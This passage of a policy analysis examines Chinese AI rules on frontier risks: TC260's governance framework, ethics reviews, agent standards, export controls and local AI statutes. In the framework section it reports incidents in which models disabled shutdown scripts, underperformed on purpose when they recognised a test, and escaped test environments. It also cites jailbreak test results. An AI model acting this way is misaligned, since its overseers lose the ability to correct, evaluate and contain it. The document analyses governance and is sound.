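The State Council regulation in that comparison is hypothetical, but official Chinese documents already discuss the dangers it would cover. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has written about AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control since 2024. Whether the targeted approach is starting to address frontier safety depends on what these documents require developers to do. The table grades the main ones by the strongest provision each contains: a mention of a risk, a recommended measure against it, or a duty that an authority can enforce.

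| Document | Date | Catastrophic risks covered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Recommends measures |
| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Cyberattacks, briefly | Recommends measures |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | None by name | Commits the state only |
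| AI ethics review measures | April 2026 | Whatever the reviewers consider | Enforceable duty to hold a review |
| Agent safety standards plan | 2026 | Agents that exceed their permissions | Recommends measures |
| CAC warnings | September 2026 | Loss of control, biological risks | Names the risk |
| Export controls on AI | October 2026 | Transfers abroad | Enforceable duty on exporters |

The two enforceable items deal with research ethics and exports. Neither creates a general duty to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

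### TC260's framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version classifies the risks of AI, matches them with countermeasures and gives guidelines for developers and users. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work on version 3.0, and the drafters included research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0 (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025), so large developers had some say in the guidelines that apply to them.

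In a short passage on weapons in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training and get better at tracing how customers use their systems.

Version 2.0 explained the danger in more detail. Developers often train models on broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about these weapons, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 also worried that terrorists could acquire this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. TC260 still recommended excluding sensitive training data, but this does little about retrieval because a model can look up documents that weren't in its training data.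 Tracing customers also doesn't work once a developer has published the model's weights. A developer would have to test the finished model to know whether its precautions had worked.

In version 1.0, TC260 covered cyberattacks by people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious code or send phishing emails. Version 3.0 adds attacks by AI agents. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, plan an attack by itself and carry it out, which in serious cases could cause a large incident without warning. TC260 also expects AI to undermine cyber defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples.

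The treatment of loss of control has changed most. In 2024 TC260 listed it last among the ethical risks, saying that AI might "in the future" acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Its technical measures for ethical risks covered discrimination and emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety, but not testing models for these behaviours.

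A year later TC260 added a principle on preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, interpreted it as a safeguard against risks to human survival, China Daily reported. A new appendix called for humans to keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system. Sheehan and Singer also quote a recommendation for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. These controls are useful as long as the model can't interfere with them.

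TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that. Its list of model risks, which starts with hallucinations, now includes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of three kinds of incident:

- Some models that users had told to shut down kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
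- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done in order to get a better result.
- Some models broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people may not be able to predict or control the speed and direction of its development.

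These passages weaken one argument for waiting. Zhang Linghan describes Chinese regulation as a response to concrete and observable risks, and TC260 now describes early signs of loss of control as having already happened. The passages also suggest that tests are a less reliable basis for regulation. If a model can recognise a test and hide an ability, passing the filing assessment proves less than it did for the chatbots of 2023.

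### What TC260 asks of developers

Version 1.0 gave fairly general advice, such as adopting secure development standards and removing functions that users might abuse. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in version 2.0, arranged by stage of work. These include being able to roll back to an earlier version of a model during development, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment, and keeping logs afterwards. Version 3.0 has its own guidelines for developing models and an appendix of about nine pages on managing the risks of agents.

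TC260 made the boldest recommendation in 2024, when it advised regulators to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and to require safety protections for them from design onwards. This would come close to a frontier safety rule, although TC260 did not specify the threshold. Two years later, none of the five targeted rules includes such a threshold, and filing still depends on whether a service reaches the public.

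TC260's later method for grading risks may have moved away from this idea. It grades an AI system by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Two of these factors depend on use, so a very capable model that a company keeps in-house could receive a low grade. Zhang Linghan's draft law has a similar weakness, because its threshold for foundation models includes scale of use.

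Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", but its only countermeasure was to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their safety mechanisms are hard for outsiders to audit.

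In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which worked on version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, describes a system in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. Applied to frontier models, this system could provide the outside checks that Chinese rules now lack.

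However, the testing is not ready. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical centre, told CCTV News that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These problems are more ordinary than a model deliberately hiding its capabilities.

The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV's *News 1+1* programme that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. Wen also thinks that companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. A developer that ignores the framework may have to explain why to the CAC when it next files a model.

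### Article 20 and the ethics reviews

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of anything in the table but requires the least of developers. It is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which mainly describes what the state will do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the article doesn't directly address specific dangers such as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Article 20's value is that ministries can base further rules on it. Legal 500 describes it as a legislative basis for later AI regulations, though a developer could dispute how far its general wording extends.

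The ethics review measures of April 2026 go further because they apply to research before any product exists. An institution's own committee or an outside service centre carries out the first review, and certain high-risk projects then go to a second group of experts. According to AI Safety in China, a service centre may carry out either review, but not both for the same project.

The trigger for expert review comes from the general measures on science ethics that the science ministry and other agencies issued in 2023. Those measures list seven kinds of research, three of which concern AI:

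- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide social attitudes; and
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve risks to safety or health.

A large chatbot project could well fall under the second item, so experts might review a frontier model because of its influence on public opinion. An agent that runs industrial equipment would probably fall under the third. A model with expert knowledge of virology that a company uses only to write software doesn't clearly match any item.

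Under the 2023 measures, a committee can approve a project, demand changes or refuse it with reasons. Researchers who disagree can appeal to the same committee. If the project needs expert review, the committee must base its decision on the experts' opinion, so a company's own committee can't simply overrule them.

The penalties for going ahead anyway are weaker. The Science and Technology Progress Law lets authorities order corrections, take back public funding and bar offenders from state-funded research for a time. These penalties are serious for a university laboratory but matter much less to a private developer that pays for its own training runs, unless it also depends on public grants or state computing centres.

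The measures could still become more useful for frontier safety without amendment. Two state-affiliated institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan to write standards on how committees assess risks and what skills reviewers need. If these standards required committees to ask for tests of biological and hacking capabilities, developers would have to consider the results before a project went ahead. For a large training run, the committee would need to review the project again once there was a model to test.

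### Emergencies and agents

On 22 September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines for AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data security and attacks on AI systems, and sort incidents into four levels of severity. The highest level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the second includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Under the guidelines, AI providers should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators.

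Concordia AI found that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. A model that escaped from a test environment would not clearly belong to any of the three types of incident. But a developer with a response team and a contact at the regulator would be better prepared for an escape than one without them.

Companies have a binding duty to report serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI is involved. Under CAC measures in force since November 2025, most network operators must do so within four hours. A developer might have to report the theft of its model weights or a break-in by its own AI agent, but it would not have to report an alarming test result, because no harm has occurred yet.

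TC260's work on agents sped up in spring 2026 after OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer, spread quickly in China. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, MIIT issued a warning through its vulnerability database in February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security issued their own in March. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program safely.

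TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents is likely to come first. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. However, AI Safety in China notes that the proposed measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These would also help against loss of control, so standards written for ordinary accidents may serve some of the purposes of frontier safety rules.

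In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The six priorities that TC260 published a few days later include agent safety and safety guardrails, but not biological weapons or the security of model weights.

The planned scope of state-backed testing has also expanded. In February 2026 CAICT, which is under MIIT, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. It also usually publishes results without naming the models, so customers can't use those results to choose between models, though regulators might learn something from them.

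### Warnings from the top and controls at the border

Senior officials now talk about these risks more openly. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 included almost the same list in version 3.0, under a principle on preventing loss of control.

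The CAC also raised loss of control and AI-related biological risks in September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The CAC has so far concentrated on social stability and data. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the government had already called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" in a November 2025 arms control white paper, but did not discuss AI in the paper's sections on biological and nuclear weapons.

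None of these statements binds developers, but they may influence what officials ask during filing. They also make it easier for a ministry to propose stricter rules without seeming hostile to the industry.

Exporters that ignore the export controls of October 2026 can face penalties, which TC260 cannot impose. But the controls are designed to determine who abroad may receive a technology, and a developer can comply with them without learning anything about its model's dangers. They also do not apply to models that a company uses within China.

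The new export controls could matter most for open weights, since anyone in the world can download them. Concordia AI judges that the controls are not the end of open-weight models. If that is right, the largest export route for Chinese AI will stay mostly open. The Straits Times notes that Chinese developers justify open weights partly on security grounds, because defenders can inspect and modify the models. Attackers can also inspect and modify them, and an export licence does not prevent this unless it depends on a safety test.

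### What developers do without a duty

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform offers some evidence of how developers behave when safety is largely voluntary. It tests models from leading Chinese and foreign companies, comparing what the models can do in dangerous fields with how well their safeguards work. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

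The next update, in August, was more worrying. Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the rise may come from changes in method, since Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform in July. Such an index can also rise because models become more capable while their safeguards stay the same, which would mean that safety work was falling behind.

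The split between misuse and loss of control is roughly what one would expect from the current rules. The filing process already requires companies to train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the same techniques can help chatbots refuse requests for help with weapons. However, no Chinese rule requires companies to check whether their models deceive evaluators.

CAICT's tests provide more detailed numbers, though only for computer code. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The main findings were:

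- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes.
- When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

These models are a year old, and attack code can work without being sophisticated. But later improvements will not reach the copies people have already downloaded.

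Developers have also taken some voluntary precautions, deciding for themselves how far to go. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in February 2026. According to Concordia AI, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model. An article in *Science* by Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan and others, including DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing and Alibaba's Fu Hongyu, urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

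### First step or substitute

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance like TC260's into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would. They have some evidence for this. Four months after version 1.0 of its guidance, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards were in force by September 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks.

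Labelling is a fairly easy case, though, because the standards added technical detail to an existing duty, while frontier safety would need a new one. TC260's 2024 proposal to register systems above a capability threshold is a better test. No ministry has turned it into a rule yet, but two years is not very long for Chinese rulemaking, since the deep synthesis rule took effect more than three years after the face-swapping app Zao went viral.

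Geopolitechs offered the opposite interpretation in September 2025, observing that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI and was keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates. The CAC has since issued its rule on AI companions, so it is clearly still willing to regulate. But that rule covers a product with obvious risks to children, and the CAC has left the most capable models to TC260's standards.

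Standards have practical advantages. Engineers can revise them every year, and companies help write them, which probably makes the tests more realistic. Sheehan and Singer write that some Chinese policy experts hope standards and evaluations will make burdensome new regulations unnecessary. That hope supports the second interpretation, although Sheehan and Singer expect some standards to become binding.

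Officials may also not consider the matter urgent. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The incidents that TC260 listed ten months later suggest that this judgement is out of date. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the Chinese government had opened AI safety for discussion but had not made up its mind, at least before Anthropic's Mythos model came out in the spring.

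Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy's drafting team, thinks the current mix of principles and low-level rules suffers from weak implementation and unclear authority. Zhou wants the State Council to have the legal power, under strict conditions, to suspend the development or deployment of an AI technology that poses an existential risk. TC260 can recommend that a developer install a circuit breaker, but it cannot order the developer to use it.

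The government is probably undecided about whether to regulate catastrophic risks, rather than following a settled plan either way. In 2026 the language on loss of control became much stronger, but developers' duties hardly changed. If the government relies on standards for much longer, it will need a way to make companies follow them when safety is expensive. Companies have treated voluntary AI standards as requirements mainly because they needed a filing number, and a developer that keeps its model in-house doesn't need one.

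## Whether a broad law would strengthen or dilute frontier safety duties

If the government decided to make frontier duties binding, the comprehensive AI law it is already planning would be an obvious place for them. That law would also cover industrial promotion, data, copyright and liability. Including those subjects might help the frontier duties become law, or it might leave little room for them.

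### What frontier duties could gain

The simplest argument for a broad bill is that it is already on the agenda. AI legislation has appeared in official plans since 2023, while no plan lists a bill or regulation on frontier models. Adding a few articles to a text that ministries are already drafting is easier than persuading the leadership to start a new project. A statute would also allow measures that only a law can impose, such as making it a crime to hide a test result. Its drafters have to decide who regulates AI in any case.

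A broad bill, unlike one containing only safety duties, also lets drafters offer companies something in return for accepting those duties. Zhang Linghan's draft would let developers train on some copyrighted works without permission, and would require developers of general-purpose AI to assess its safety and report the results. A company might accept the safety requirements in order to train on those works.

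Some supporters don't think promotion and safety compete. In the forum collected by Webster and Zhou, Johanna Costigan recounts that Wang Jun, who worked on the Academy's draft, linked the industry's limited growth to consumers' distrust and argued that clear obligations would improve the business environment. Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California similarly describes law as infrastructure for innovation in DigiChina's *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Driverless cars could not leave the laboratory until regulators created test zones and wrote rules on liability and insurance. Robotaxis have now expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities.

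Unlike a robotaxi company, a frontier developer can already train a model and use it in-house without anyone's permission, so a testing duty opens no new market to it. The argument about trust is somewhat better, because a disaster caused by one developer would hurt the others too. But each developer would still prefer its competitors to bear the cost of preventing one.

### What they could lose

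A broad bill cannot pass until its most contested part is settled. Developers and rights holders have disagreed for years about copyright in training data, and the Supreme People's Court left the question open again in September 2026. Few people in that dispute object to testing models for knowledge of pathogens, but putting both issues in one bill would delay the testing requirement until the copyright dispute was settled.

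The bill's purpose could also matter, because officials tend to interpret vague duties in light of what a law is for. The official plans describe the aim as AI's "healthy development", which leaves room for safety. But if thorough testing would delay a launch by three months, an official whose job is to promote the industry may accept a quicker test.

Even within the safety chapter, frontier duties would compete with rules on deepfakes, biased algorithms, harm to children and lost jobs. Those problems already have victims who can complain to legislators, so drafters could write a long and sensible safety chapter without mentioning biological weapons.

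The most serious danger of a broad law is probably that lawmakers could drop its frontier articles late in the process and still pass a useful AI law. They could hardly drop those articles from a regulation devoted to frontier models, because nothing would be left of it.

The Cybersecurity Law amendment is the one national precedent, and it is a small one. It put support for AI research and infrastructure beside safety regulation, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), and it gave developers no detailed duties. One article of a law is weak evidence, however, and China's cities and provinces have written whole statutes on AI.

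### How local AI statutes divide their attention

Local AI regulations are the closest thing China has to broad AI laws. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first two in 2022, and more followed in 2026. The table counts the articles in the two older texts and the chapters or main subjects in four newer ones, excluding general and supplementary provisions.

| Regulation | Status | Promotion | Safety and governance |
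|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | In force since November 2022 | 50 of 73 articles (68%) | 10 articles (14%) |
| Shanghai | In force since October 2022 | 51 of 72 articles (71%) | 7 articles (10%) |
| Suzhou | In force since 1 December 2026 | Four main subjects | One |
| City of Nanjing | Draft, first reading June 2026 | Four chapters | One |
| Xiamen | Draft, second reading October 2026 | Four chapters | One |
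| Jiangsu province | Draft, going to the full provincial congress in early 2027 | Most of the text | A short part |

(The city of Nanjing's draft is separate from the basic law written by scholars at Nanjing University.)

The proportions have barely changed in four years. Xinhua Daily's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026) even lists safety governance among the "promotion measures" in Suzhou's regulation. But counting articles is crude, since one article requiring a permit could matter more than fifty offering subsidies, and the content of the safety provisions is better evidence.

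Article 72 of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) requires people engaged in AI research or its application to assess how AI products and services might harm national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. The 2023 generative AI measures exclude research that doesn't lead to a public service, so the broad local law covers more research than the later targeted rule.

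However, the article sets no test or threshold and does not require anyone to send the assessment to a regulator. The penalty clause covers banned acts, such as endangering national security or discriminating against users, and refers to other laws for the punishment. A developer that skipped the assessment would apparently face no penalty under the regulation itself.

The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) puts high-risk products on a list and requires a compliance review for them (Article 65). The same article lets departments list minor violations they will not punish. Article 9 mentions a "negative list" for AI research and applications, the same term the Academy uses for AI that needs a permit. Shanghai's version comes straight after a sentence encouraging all innovation the law doesn't prohibit, so it looks more like a reassurance to innovators than a licensing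 system. Three of the seven safety articles cover biometrics, the treatment of workers, and services for groups such as older and disabled people.

Both cities left the details of high-risk regulation to separate measures by their municipal governments. Neither regulation contains a specific duty on weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control, which is unsurprising because both cities legislated before ChatGPT came out.

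### The 2026 drafts

The newer texts are a fairer test. They all still have "promotion" in their titles, but Liaowang found their safety provisions more specific and firmer than those of 2022. The drafters have collected existing national requirements, such as model assessments, ethics review, filing and labels, in one place. They have also added some duties:

- Generative AI providers in Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou would have to prevent unlawful content and set up review and emergency procedures.
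- Algorithm providers in Hangzhou would have to assess fairness and explainability, and tell users about an algorithm's limitations.
- Hangzhou would also act against employers that use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs.
- Guangzhou would forbid the use of AI in settings such as automated driving and medical assistance without an effective way to intervene, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026).

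Guangzhou's ban comes closest to a rule against loss of control, but whether it applies depends on what people use the AI for. It might not cover a developer whose agent writes software inside its own laboratory. Hangzhou's draft calls for safety risk assessments and emergency response, according to Merits & Tree, and officials could use that wording to cover dangerous capabilities. None of the provisions of the 2026 texts reported in the press specifically addresses AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control.

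Jiangsu's draft is the clearest example of how a frontier concern can change when it is written into a broad law. The magazine Liaowang mentions recent disclosures that agents had behaved in untrustworthy ways during training, and says these make it more urgent to keep AI explainable and under human control. It then presents Jiangsu's duty to explain algorithmic decisions on request, in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice, as a response. That duty would help someone whose loan application a bank has rejected, but it would do very little to reveal an agent that was deceiving its testers. Liaowang made the link between the two, and Jiangsu's drafters may never have had agents in mind. If they didn't, the draft is an even weaker answer to the agent problem.

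Liaowang reports that the drafts sort AI mainly by the risk of the application, so they could put a very capable model in a low tier, as TC260's grading method could. In a partial exception, Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division of Hangzhou's development and reform commission, said the level of regulation should depend on a system's degree of intelligence as well as its use.

Legislative review may not strengthen the texts on safety either. When Jiangsu's draft had its first reading in July, the provincial congress's finance and economic committee suggested cheaper computing power, favourable energy and carbon quotas for data centres, and more AI in government services, according to Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). The article reports no safety suggestions from the committee. On 2 December the province's standing committee voted to send the draft to the full congress, according to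 Jiaohuidian News's *江苏省十四届人大常委会第二十六次会议闭幕* (2026).

National lawmakers might well do better than local ones. Cities compete for AI companies, and a strict city could lose its developers to another. Local legislators may also reasonably assume that catastrophic risks are Beijing's responsibility. They could create their own permits, but their failure to do so is better evidence of their incentives than of what a national bill would contain.

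The experts Liaowang interviewed want national legislation to settle questions that local texts can't. The first two they raise are who is liable when AI causes harm and who owns training data and AI output. Both are important and could easily take up most of a drafting committee's time.

### Narrow rules soften too

Breadth is not the only cause of dilution, because the targeted generative AI measures also lost their strict provisions during public consultation. Webster and Zhou noted in 2023 that the government revised the measures significantly before they took effect. The CAC published the draft in April 2023 and the final text in July.

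| Subject | April draft | July final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development as well as public services | Excludes research and in-house use that leads to no public service | Softer |
| Security assessment and filing | Every provider, before offering the service to the public | Only services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity | Softer on paper |
| Quality of training data | Provider must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve quality | Softer |
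| Users' identity | Provider must verify it | No such duty in the measures | Softer |
| Unlawful output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider must correct the problem, with no fixed deadline, and report it | Mixed |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Softer |

Some of these changes were improvements. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are accurate, so the original duty on training data would have put every developer in breach from the first day. The change to filing had little practical effect, because providers of public chatbots still have to file.

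Frontier safety lost the most from the narrower scope, because the measures left out in-house use. They did not need to cover it for their main purpose, which was to control the content chatbots show the public.

The companion rule changed in both directions between December 2025 and April 2026. Besides the weaker duty to step in when a user is in crisis, AI Safety in China lists these changes:

- **Scope (Article 2).** The draft covered all human-like AI, not only services for continuous emotional interaction.
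- **Purpose (Chapter 2 and Article 6).** The chapter on regulating services became one on "promotion and regulation", and childcare joined the list of encouraged uses.
- **Content for minors (Article 8).** The final rule added a ban on content that may lead children to copy unsafe behaviour or develop extreme emotions.
- **Protection of minors (Article 14).** The final rule replaced one special mode for minors with several for different ages, and added the ban on virtual partners and relatives.

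*AI Safety in China* concludes that the CAC removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The same revision also tightened child protection, so industry pressure does not weaken every requirement. Children are sympathetic victims, and a company can comply with child protection rules by switching off a feature.

The final AI ethics review measures were also stricter than the draft, because they dropped an exception to the duty to form a committee. But forming a committee is a much smaller burden than postponing a model.

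Frontier duties share features with both the provisions that softened and those that became stricter. They would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, which makes them practicable, and tests for dangerous capabilities already exist. But they would cover AI development, which the government chose not to regulate in 2023, and they would protect people whom no disaster has yet harmed. Angela Zhang uses "trigger-based regulation", a term in the new five-year plan, to describe a system in which the state tolerates uncertainty until problems become "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". Under such a system, ministries would probably weaken frontier duties, whatever legal form they took, until an alarming incident changed their minds.

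A narrow rule protects frontier duties only if they are its main subject. The generative AI measures were narrow, but frontier safety was at most a side effect of their original scope, so the drafters could easily give it up. The AI companion rule lost some of its requirements but remained a rule about emotional dependence. Consultation would probably change a regulation on frontier models in the same way, lengthening deadlines and raising thresholds but leaving some testing duty intact. In a comprehensive law, the same few articles would be as easy to drop as in-house use was in 2023.

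### Which ministries would shape the bill

The CAC published the April draft of the generative AI measures alone. Six other bodies also signed the softer final version, including the NDRC, the science ministry and MIIT, which all have an interest in AI's growth. These agencies may have weakened the text, but companies and lawyers also lobbied publicly against the draft, and the CAC could have changed its own mind. None of the agencies has published any objections to the draft.

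Local statutes give better evidence of who takes charge when a law covers AI broadly. In Shenzhen, the industry and information technology bureau is the main authority. It also does the daily work of the city's AI ethics committee and receives complaints about unsafe AI, while the local cyberspace office comes last in a long list of supporting departments. Shanghai put its industry department in charge and left online content and cybersecurity to the cyberspace office. Guangzhou's draft would give the lead to the development and reform department, supported by the industry, science and data departments, according to Guangzhou Daily's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026). In Jiangsu, the head of the provincial industry department presented the bill to legislators.

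The local counterparts of MIIT and the NDRC lead on broad AI laws, whereas the CAC leads on most of the targeted rules. If this division held nationally, moving frontier duties from a targeted rule to a comprehensive law could also move them from a regulator concerned mainly with content to one concerned mainly with growth. Neither regulator is ideal for overseeing these duties. The CAC has more experience of blocking product launches, while MIIT's research academy has more experience of testing models for deception and misuse.

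How the ministries would bargain over a national bill is a matter of inference, because they negotiate in private. Their existing roles suggest what each might want:

| Body | What it would probably defend | Likely effect on frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Its filing system and control over public services | Checks at release, with less interest in models that stay in-house |
| MIIT | Standards, testing and industrial growth | Better tests, but perhaps voluntary ones |
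| Science ministry | Ethics review and research freedom | Earlier review, with weak penalties |
| NDRC | Computing infrastructure and wide use of AI | Possibly a view of large training runs, but little appetite for delaying them |

A frontier model passes through all four areas between the planning of its training run and its release. The easiest compromise would be to let each ministry keep authority over its own stage. A developer might then describe a training run to one ministry, show an ethics committee its research plan, and file the finished chatbot with the CAC. Each body would get useful information, but perhaps none would learn that a model had hidden an ability in one test and revealed it in another.

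The ministries could also avoid a dispute through vague wording, agreeing that "relevant departments" will supervise high-risk AI under measures to be written later, much as Shenzhen and Shanghai did. The bill would pass sooner, but the argument over frontier models would resume afterwards with less pressure to settle it.

Rivalry between agencies could also help frontier duties. Qiheng Chen argued in the 2023 forum that defining a new AI regulator's remit would require deciding which harms existing laws can't address. Existing agencies already handle most of the usual candidates. The CAC, for example, covers privacy and online content, and the market regulator covers competition. Fewer agencies cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A ministry that wanted a larger role in AI might therefore champion frontier duties, and the others would lose relatively little by agreeing. The Academy's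 proposed national AI office could use the same argument to justify its existence.

Drafters of a comprehensive law could reduce the risk of diluting frontier duties by putting them in a separate chapter with one named regulator and its own trigger, based on computing power or test results. They would also have to keep the general exemptions for research and open source from applying to that chapter. The chapter could take effect before the rest of the law, so that its duties would not have to wait for regulations on copyright or data. But lawmakers would still have to settle those subjects before passing the bill, a delay that a State Council regulation on frontier models could avoid.
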